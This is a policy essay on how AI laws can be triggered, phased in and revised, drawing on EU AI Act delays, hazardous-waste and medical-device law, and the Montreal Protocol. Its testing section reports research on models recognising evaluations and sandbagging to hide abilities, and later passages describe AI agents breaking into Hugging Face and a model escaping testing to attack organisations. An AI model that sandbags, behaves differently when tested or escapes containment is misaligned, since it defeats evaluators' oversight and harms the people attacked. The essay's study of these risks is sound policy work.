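### If-then commitments

The most direct trigger for a duty would be a dangerous ability, since neither computing nor spending is dangerous in itself. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer names an ability in advance and promises a safeguard if a model has it. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get this help from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on the promise, because it requires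 little of the developer until the ability appears.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all adopted policies of this type. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with such weapons. The policy thus changed the company's conduct before anyone had proved the danger. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fell short, and ARI argues that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their promises.

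Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* gives three reasons why voluntary commitments are insufficient: they do not bind every developer, they carry no penalties, and private companies decide how much safety is enough. Lawmakers have dealt with the first two more than the third. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds a common structure in the EU's Code of Practice, S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which companies still choose the thresholds. Under the Code, a developer defines tiers of capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimates when it will reach that tier.

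Zhang and colleagues want China to require such policies too. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The yellow lines are useful because safeguards take time to build, and a developer that starts only when its model can already help make a weapon won't have them ready when they are needed.

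### Whether tests find dangerous abilities

A capability trigger works only if somebody runs a good test and believes the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it also gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, since finding one would place a duty on them. A legislature can partly fix this by requiring tests at set points, such as before any release, but that requirement cannot make the tests reliable.

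A model that recognizes a test could behave differently in it, and the evidence from 2025 was discouraging. Needham and colleagues showed models records of tests and of ordinary use, and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), led by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether deliberate underperformance can be detected. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably identify the deceptive models from their answers, because they imitated weaker models convincingly. Further training on a correct example of the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been hiding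 anything. Because the deceptive models had been trained to deceive, the study shows that the tests can fail but not how often they do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The false transcripts from the July 2026 Hugging Face attack would also have misled any tester who relied on them.

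Human trials avoid some of these problems, but small trials often give the wrong result. The tighter version of clause 1 starts the Institute's work if amateurs with a model succeed at least twice as often as amateurs with a search engine. Suppose 10% succeed with the search engine and the model triples this to 30%. With 20 people in each group, the trial would miss this effect by chance about 22% of the time. If the model were no better than the search engine, the trial would raise a false alarm about 31% of the time (counting any success with the model as an alarm when nobody succeeds without it). With 200 people in each group, both error rates fall to about 2 or 3%. A law that sets a ratio therefore also needs to set a minimum number of volunteers.

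A clear demonstration of a dangerous ability is enough evidence to start a duty, since a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. Failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that it is absent. The law could follow Anthropic's 2025 approach and apply the safeguard unless the developer can rule the ability out. That would better protect the public when tests miss a dangerous ability, but developers would pay for some safeguards they did not need.

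### Laws written as decision trees

Skladany would extend the if-then structure to the whole statute. Lawmakers would set out several possible futures and enact a response to each. If AI destroys jobs, the statute could add unemployment benefits or raise taxes on the rich, and if employment grows, it could improve sick leave. If evidence shows that AI harms children's education, the statute would restrict their access to it, and if AI helps, schools would get more money for it. Companies would know in advance which rules would apply in each case, and legislators would not have to guess which future to prepare for.

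This has some appeal for frontier AI because a "no" answer needs a response as much as a "yes" does. But each branch needs a measurable condition, and Leicht's doubts about writing good conditions apply to all of them. For instance, employment could fall because of a recession, so the statute would need a method for determining how much of the fall to attribute to AI. The number of outcomes also grows quickly. Three yes-or-no questions can produce eight, and a legislature has to find a majority for each one.

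Skladany's sliding scales seem more practical. Under an ordinary limit, the developer of the model in the worked example has no duty at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the full duty at 1.056 × 10^26. A scale could instead require 20 days of government testing at 5 × 10^25 operations, 40 at 10^26 and 60 at 2 × 10^26, so a developer would gain little by stopping just short of any number. The scale would not help with the efficient model that scores well with little computing, unless the law based it on something else.

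### Waiting until compliance is cheap

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI to take over much of the work of complying with AI rules, including running tests, watching for incidents and writing reports. They therefore propose an "automatability trigger", which would bring a duty into force only when software can do most of the work of complying with it at an acceptable price.

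Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports certain model weights without authorization. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost. Human experts currently do much of the testing for this, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test:

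- wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models outside the law and misses no more than 1% of those inside it
- costs no more than $10,000 per model
- is available to every covered company on fair terms
- produces a summary that a person can easily review

Computing and spending thresholds usually spare small companies the costs, whereas this trigger would cap costs for all companies. Software companies would also learn from it that a market for such tools was coming. The idea comes from people on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation, which suggests that it could attract a broad coalition.

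They also acknowledge the main danger, that the harmful ability might arrive before the cheap test. The two-year illustration shows when that risk is worth taking. Suppose the duty costs 1 this year but software will cut the cost to 0.1 next year. Imposing it now costs 1.1 over two years. Waiting for the software means an expected harm of 1.35 in the first year and a compliance cost of 0.1 in the second, or 1.45 in total, so the committee should act at once. If the probability of a real danger were 5% instead of 15%, the total for waiting would be only 0.55, and waiting would be the better choice. The trigger therefore suits risks whose expected harm is smaller than today's cost of compliance and is a poor fit for the catastrophic risks that most frontier AI laws address.

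The error rates would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. Few such models exist, and building hundreds of them to validate a test would itself be dangerous. The Secretary would therefore have to make a judgment on thin evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier also mention the risk that somebody could use an accurate automated test to train a model to become better at designing pathogens.

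Some costs will not fall much, because software can't physically guard a data center or shorten a mandatory six-month wait. The trigger would work best for paperwork and routine monitoring, where starting late does the least harm.

### From notice of a training run to prior approval

The triggers described so far mostly switch a duty on or off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes duties that grow heavier in stages, with each stage building on information that companies supplied in the previous one.

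| Subject | Starting duty | Next stage | Possible final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Notify the government in advance | Submit a risk assessment before training | Obtain approval before training |
| Security | Describe existing protections | Meet stricter written standards | Withstand attacks by foreign states |
| Data centers | Report large centers | Supply detailed usage reports to auditors | Admit inspectors |
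| Finished models | Share the company's own test results | Allow independent tests | Obtain approval before release |

A developer planning a large training run would at first only have to give notice. Later it would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities, security arrangements and testing plans. Nuclear operators write similar "safety cases" when they build and run power plants. Independent assessors could comment on the argument. In the final stage, the developer could not begin the run until a regulator was satisfied, as is already the case for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. To enforce these rules, governments could allow only companies that comply to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

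The amount of computing used for training is the natural trigger for notice because a developer knows it in advance. The burden is small because few companies attempt such large training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. The EU already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. An American reporting rule based on 10^26 operations ended when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

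Belfield says only that a country would move from one stage to the next as AI becomes more capable and the risks rise. He does not specify a trigger, which is the hardest part of a staged law. One option is a second computing limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. Two of these would license or monitor training above 10^25 operations and forbid it above 10^27, while another would use 10^22 and 10^24. The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that nobody has a strong scientific reason for any of them.

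The Sample Act could use a different kind of trigger for each stage. From a fixed date, developers would have to give notice of any planned run above 10^26 operations. Risk assessments would start when an independent test showed that any developer's model could substantially help an amateur attack a power grid, because the next models would probably be able to do so too. Prior approval would be required only after the Institute had published criteria for granting it, because without criteria a regulator could only approve everything or refuse on instinct.

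Approval before training is also harder to justify than approval before release, because the regulator has to judge a model that does not exist yet, using the developer's forecasts and tests of earlier models. The case for it is strongest where harm could occur before release, through theft of the weights or a model escaping during testing. If the concern is misuse by customers, the regulator can wait until there is a model to test.

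## Deadlines, and what happens when a study or standard is late

Some legal duties take effect only after a study or technical standard is finished, and that work is often late. EPA delivered its mercury study more than four years after Congress's deadline. A statute can provide for a missed deadline in three ways: the duty does not apply until the work is complete, the duty moves to a later date, or a default duty takes effect.

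The response to a missed deadline also affects whether anyone misses it, since a company that gains from a delay can prolong it by disputing data or asking for another round of comments.

If drafters don't consider that a required step might be late, the duties that depend on it usually don't start. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duty, for example, never starts if no verifier gets a license.

### An automatic ban on burying waste

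*Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources*, an article from the mid-1980s, put American hazardous waste at 250 million metric tons a year. Companies disposed of much of it in landfills, ponds and deep wells, and many of these sites leaked. Congress had told EPA in 1976 to regulate the waste, but by 1984 many members thought the agency was unable or unwilling to write the rules.

In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Congress set dates on which land disposal of listed wastes would become illegal. EPA could replace each ban with a treatment standard, which specified how a company had to treat a waste before burying it. For instance, a company might have to burn a solvent before burying the ash. If EPA wrote no standard, the company could not bury the waste at all.

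| Waste | Deadline | If EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban |
| Liquids with cyanides, toxic metals, strong acids or PCBs, and some similar wastes | 8 July 1987 | Ban |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Softer default |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Softer default |
| Last third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban |

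Lawyers called the softer default the "soft hammer". A company could go on using a landfill or pond if the site had modern protections, such as double liners, and the company certified that it had looked for a practical way to treat the waste and found none. Other kinds of land disposal, such as deep injection, could continue as before. Under the "hard hammer", land disposal became illegal.

EPA issued a rule by each of the five dates, sometimes on the last day. But the rules of 1988 and 1989 left many wastes without a standard, and EPA dealt with those only in May 1990, just before the hard hammer was due to take effect. EPA was thus late only for individual wastes, and only where the penalty was milder than a ban.

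Wastes that EPA listed after 1984 allow an even closer comparison. Congress gave the agency six months to write a treatment standard for each of them, but set no default that would apply if it missed the deadline. EPA added a large group of toxic wastes in March 1990 and did not issue standards for the organic ones until September 1994, about four years late. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* groups this and several other later rules into phases. The same agency was doing the same kind of work under the same law, so the missing default probably explains much of the difference.

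Part of the difference may also have arisen because EPA had to take staff from other work to meet the deadlines with hammers. The amendments set 72 deadlines, 58 of which required action within two and a half years. One deadline without a hammer required EPA to decide by February 1986 whether wastes from several industries were hazardous. An environmental group sued over the delay in 1989, and EPA reached its final decision on dye and pigment wastes in 2005, 19 years late.

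An EPA official estimated in 1986 that the law would cost companies about $20 billion a year by the 1990s, compared with $1 billion to $3 billion under the old program. The land disposal ban accounted for only part of that cost. EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment plants, and it gave companies three extra months to comply with the last rule.

EPA based its standards on the best available treatment technology and dropped an earlier plan to also use health-based limits. In 1989 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not properly explained this choice, and in 1992 the court threw out parts of the last rule, including provisions that let companies dilute wastes instead of treating them.

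A more basic criticism is that Congress was doing EPA's job. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, observes that many of the provisions are nearly indistinguishable from the regulations EPA was supposed to write. A legislature that wants a default duty has to write a technical rule itself, before it has the study or standard it is waiting for. This was fairly easy in 1984 because anyone could understand a ban on burying waste, and companies could pay to treat, burn or reduce the waste instead.

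### Medical devices that kept a lighter route

Congress did the opposite when it began to regulate medical devices in 1976. Under the law it passed, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class III contains the riskiest, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. The maker of a new class III device must normally give FDA evidence, typically from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

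Device types already on sale could use a lighter route, known as 510(k), until FDA issued a regulation for each type. The maker only has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and that older device may never have gone through a full review. In 1990 Congress ordered FDA either to move each of these types into a lower class or to schedule it for full review, but again did not say what would happen if FDA did neither.

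GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) reports that between 2003 and 2007, FDA let 228 class III devices onto the market through a lighter review and approved 170 original applications after a full review. In October 2008, 32 years after the law passed, 20 class III device types that had used the lighter review in those years could still do so. FDA did not give a time frame for changing this when GAO asked.

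The lighter route still screened devices, since a third of the class III applications on it failed or were withdrawn. But class III devices were more likely than lower-risk ones to be implants or to sustain life. After GAO's report, FDA ordered makers of the older types to submit safety and effectiveness information (Mondaq, *FDA issues order requiring safety and effectiveness information from older medical devices*). In a later update, also titled *Medical Devices*, GAO still found limited progress.

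Metal-on-metal hip implants were one of the older types. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, brought one to the American market by the lighter route in 2005. It recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. A full review would normally have required clinical evidence first, though it might still have missed the problem. The FDA began requiring full reviews for this type of hip in 2016.

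The exemption was probably sensible in 1976, when FDA could not have reviewed every existing device at once and a ban would have taken useful ones away from patients. It lasted so long because it had no end date, which let a busy agency keep putting off the next regulation.

### What research says about deadlines

A deadline is often weak if the law doesn't specify what takes effect when it is missed. In 1985, two environmental research institutes found that EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. The deadlines may still have helped, since EPA might have taken even longer without them.

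In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell used a large database of federal rulemaking to compare rules with and without deadlines. They found that deadlines shortened the process only modestly and that agencies with a deadline were more likely to skip the usual public comment period before a rule took effect. The comparison is imperfect because Congress doesn't assign deadlines at random. It may set them for the most controversial rules, which would take longer anyway.

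Drug approval offers some of the best evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. Since 1992, FDA has had target dates for finishing its reviews of new drugs, and it approves many drugs shortly before those dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were several times more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a serious new warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but kept their main conclusion. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern.

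Reviews of drugs with unclear evidence may be more likely to last until the target date, so the deadline may not have caused all of these problems. Still, a reviewer who runs out of time is likely to miss something, and a default duty probably increases this risk by adding pressure to finish.

### The EU AI Act's calendar

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 with a full timetable. Most of its duties concern AI systems, not models, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and border control, as well as safety components of products such as lifts and toys.

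In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several of the AI Act's dates. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the act will take full effect in 2028, although some older systems have until 2030 to comply.

| Date | What applies or falls due | What happened to the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force | – |
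| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; a duty to train staff in AI | Kept; the omnibus later weakened the training duty |
| 2 May 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Published 10 July 2025 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; countries name their enforcement authorities | First part kept; several countries were late |
| 2 February 2026 | Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Missed |
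| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot; Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | Kept |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 | Bans are new; marking moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models sold before August 2025 must comply; countries open regulatory "sandboxes" for supervised testing | Sandboxes moved from 2 August 2026 |
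| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Kept |
| 31 December 2030 | Older AI in the EU's large border, visa and police databases must comply | Kept |

Under the original EU AI Act, the high-risk duties would begin on 2 August 2026 even if the technical standards were late. A company without a harmonised standard to follow would have to show compliance some other way, and the Commission could write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver. EU legislators removed this default duty six days before it would have taken effect.

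### Why the European standards were late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act was final. The two bodies reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then updated the request to match the final act. It listed ten subjects, from accuracy to cybersecurity, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later.

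The standards bodies missed that deadline too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures they adopted in October. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote. If it did, comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version. The new target was the last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to begin.

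Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to complex work, limited resources, a tight timetable, and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. The committee could not simply adopt international standards, because they had no equivalent for some of the act's requirements. The act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas many management standards help a company control risks to itself.

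The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a fundamental step towards compliance. It gained legal force as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, which is probably easier to standardise than how accurate or robust a system must be.

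Governments were late as well. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on what counts as high-risk. This was the second deadline it had missed, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Several member states had still not named their enforcement bodies. A company trying to comply early might have had no standard to follow, no official guidance on whether the rules covered its system, and no enforcement body to ask.

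### A movable start date, then a fixed one

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission decided that enough support existed, companies would have had six months to prepare for the duties on stand-alone systems and twelve for those on products. If it never made that decision, the duties would still have begun on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

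If the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 February 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 1 August. This design let a late standard delay the duties, but only until a final date, and it would have fixed the main flaw in the device law. But companies could not have known more than six months ahead when the duties would begin, and they would have gained from every delay in the standards until the final date.

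Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the condition and kept only the final dates. The adopted text says this was done to provide legal certainty and avoid further delay. It also says the Commission "should ensure" that the supporting measures are ready in time, but this statement is in the preamble and provides no fallback if they are late.

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that legislators gave companies only until December 2026 to mark AI-generated content from existing systems, though the Commission had wanted to give them until February 2027.

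The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Until then, companies had to prepare for duties that most of them expected to be postponed. Those that had spent money to be ready on time were worse off than those that had counted on a delay, so companies may be less willing to trust the 2027 date.

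### Whether the postponement was right

Supporters of delay argue that a duty without standards costs more and protects people less. Each company would have to interpret the duty itself, and might have to start again when the standard appeared. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards help companies turn legal requirements into concrete procedures. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the extra time.

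The argument is strongest for products that need an outside assessment before sale, because a duty to get one amounts to a ban if a country has not approved anyone to do it. The argument is weaker for duties that a company can meet without a detailed standard, such as keeping records and having a person supervise the system. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, which would have been a reasonable compromise.

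The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not publish a full impact assessment, saying there were no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. But there was at least one alternative, since legislators chose fixed dates instead of a movable one. The estimate also leaves out the harm to people whom a biased hiring or credit system wrongly rejects during the delay.

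Some drawbacks of the 16-month postponement will continue well beyond 2027, because it lets more products into an exemption that may last for years. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The exemption is much like the one for old medical devices. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from the start.

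Critics of heavy regulation are also dissatisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only gave Brussels more time. If she is right, the same complaints will return in 2027. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

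### Enforcement against general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, even though they too lacked harmonised standards. The Code of Practice was ten weeks late, but it was published three weeks before the duties began and gave companies something to follow. An imperfect substitute that arrived in time seems to have done more to keep these duties on schedule than a planned set of complete standards did for the high-risk duties. It also helped that the general-purpose duties covered far fewer companies.

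For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It used the first of these powers within about ten weeks. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation and how companies monitor use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

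The requests followed two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January, though officially it was still assessing their replies.

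The main dispute is whether the act covers these events. The act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether it applies to models that escape from a test. The Commission could argue that a company that fails to contain a dangerous test has failed to assess and reduce risk. OpenAI might point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. A year without enforcement gives companies time to adjust, but it can leave the law unclear when something goes wrong.

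The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but also prepared for stricter enforcement of them, by giving the AI Office further powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. The Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission estimated that the extra work in its proposal would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other posts.

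### A default for frontier AI

In waste disposal, a ban and an exemption were both bearable for a while. A company that could not bury its waste could pay to burn it, and an extra year of dumping caused serious but mostly local harm. With frontier AI, either one could be much more harmful.

If the Institute in the Sample Act were a year late and the default banned new releases, developers that release a model every few months would have to hold back several models. Users would go without the newer models' benefits, including any safety improvements, and foreign competitors might catch up. Some of the danger would also remain, because the ban wouldn't cover internal use, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI was using internally.

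An exemption leaves the public exposed for as long as the Institute takes to finish its work. As the two-year calculation showed, this is especially serious if the harm is irreversible or grows quickly. Experience with medical devices suggests that the exemption could also last longer than anyone intended.

The European experience suggests that a default may never take effect if the legislature finds it too harsh, so the strictest default on paper may protect people less than a milder one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected harm without a standard is 10. A ban on releases would prevent all of it but has only a 30% chance of surviving the developers' lobbying, so on average it prevents 3. A milder default that would prevent half the harm and has a 90% chance of surviving prevents 4.5 on average.

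The 60-day testing period in clause 5 is a milder default of this kind. It delays each release by a known period and gives the Office information it needs anyway. However, the Office could find a serious danger on day 59 and have no power to stop the release on day 61. The legislature could add a short emergency order with court review, like the one ARI proposes, and extend the testing duty to models that developers use internally.

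Congress's mix of soft and hard hammers suggests a way to increase the pressure gradually. For the first year that the standard was late, developers would have to submit to testing and certify that they had looked for better safeguards and were using the best practical ones. After that, they would have to match the strictest safeguard already in use. A legislature can write this rule today because it refers to existing practice.

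Another option is to make a draft binding if the final version is late. Under a 1990 law on nutrition labels, FDA's proposed rules would become final if the agency did not issue final rules by November 1992. For AI, this approach would encourage the Institute to publish a careful draft and developers to comment on it seriously. It works only if a draft exists, so the act would also need a deadline for the draft and a testing duty that applies if the Institute misses that deadline.

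The default should also apply when the Office is late with its finding under clause 1, because a late finding can currently delay everything after it. The testing duty seems the best default here, because it is light enough to impose before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

Even with these defaults, the Institute could publish a poor standard on the last day to avoid triggering one. In waste disposal, courts and EPA could repair a bad rule later, but a weak AI standard could let a developer release a dangerous model before the standard was fixed. The act could let the Institute take one extension of up to six months if it published its unfinished work and explained what was missing. The testing duty would stay in force throughout, so developers would still want the standard, and the Institute could take more time to get it right without missing its deadline.

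## Revising duties as knowledge grows

A standard that is issued on time can still be out of date a year later. Clause 6 of the Sample Act provides three tools for this: a scheduled review, a delegated power to change the computing threshold by rule, and an expiry clause. Some laws use a fourth tool, a ratchet, which allows a rule to be changed in only one direction.

The tools differ in who must act before the rule changes, and therefore in who benefits when those people are busy or deadlocked.

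| Tool | Who must act to change the rule | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Whoever receives the review, often the legislature | The rule stays | Those who like the present rule |
| Delegated power | An agency | The rule stays | Those who like the present rule |
| Expiry clause | Nobody; supporters need a majority to keep the rule | The rule ends | Those whom the rule restricts |
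| Ratchet | An agency in one direction, the legislature in the other | The rule stays | Those who like the present rule |

A scheduled review is the weakest of these tools, because a reviewer can find a fault and leave it in place. The yearly recommendations under California's S.B. 53, for example, don't oblige the legislature to act. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that nine US agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and that few changes followed. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Agencies may have chosen to review rules they already wanted to change, but the contrast still suggests that the result depends heavily on who runs the agency.

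### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known success of delegated revision is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers had not yet settled its cause when governments met in Montreal two years later.

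The governments agreed on a modest first step, halving the main CFCs by the end of the century. They also agreed to commission expert assessments of the science, environmental effects, technology and costs at least every four years, and to reconsider the limits based on the findings. They tightened the limits twice within five years. All cuts in the table are relative to 1986 and apply to developed countries.

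| Meeting | Main CFCs | Halons (used in fire extinguishers) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, full phase-out from 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, full phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, full phase-out from 1996 | Full phase-out from 1994 |

A hypothetical country that used 100,000 tonnes of these CFCs in 1986 could have used 80,000 tonnes in 1996 under the original schedule. The London schedule reduced this limit to 50,000 tonnes, and the Copenhagen schedule reduced it to zero, except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had about ten more years for each step.

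The speed came from a procedure called adjustment. At least six months before a meeting, a government proposes a stricter limit on a chemical that the treaty already lists. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limit binds every party about six months after the formal notice, including any that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

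Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The difference mattered when companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty did not list HFCs, so governments could not use an adjustment to limit them. They instead adopted an amendment in 2016, which the United States ratified in 2022.

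The adjustment procedure did not guarantee progress. If nobody had acted, the limit would have stayed at half, which would have benefited CFC producers. But the producers' interests changed. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining and that CFCs were largely responsible for the Antarctic loss. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would stop making them. DuPont and its competitors were developing substitutes, and a stricter CFC limit would create a market for them.

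It also helped that few companies produced CFCs (five made all those produced in the United States) and that scientists could check the results independently. In 2018 researchers found from air samples that somebody was emitting a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

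Frontier AI also has few producers, but the other conditions are mostly missing. A developer has no obvious substitute to sell in place of a dangerous model, except perhaps a safer one that may be less capable. Outsiders can't find out what a company is running on its own computers by sampling the air. The distinction between adjustments and amendments also applies to AI. The Office can change the number in the computing threshold but not the metric, so it would have to wait for a new law if the danger came from something the metric doesn't measure, just as the Montreal Protocol needed an amendment to cover HFCs.

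### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The United States set strict rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, and later relaxed them. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might spread disease or cancer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976. These banned several kinds of experiment, such as transferring genes for potent toxins, and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully to a sealed one with airlocks. Riskier work also required bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

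Evidence then accumulated that the main worry was exaggerated. Most of the experiments used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. At a 1977 workshop, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause epidemics, even by accident. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus.

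NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in January 1979 and again over the next few years. By the early 1980s, most work with E. coli K-12 needed no special containment, and case-by-case review had replaced the bans.

NIH could revise its recombinant DNA guidelines quickly because they were conditions on its grants. The NIH director could change them after public notice and advice from an expert committee. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, each relaxation might have needed another vote. However, the guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily.

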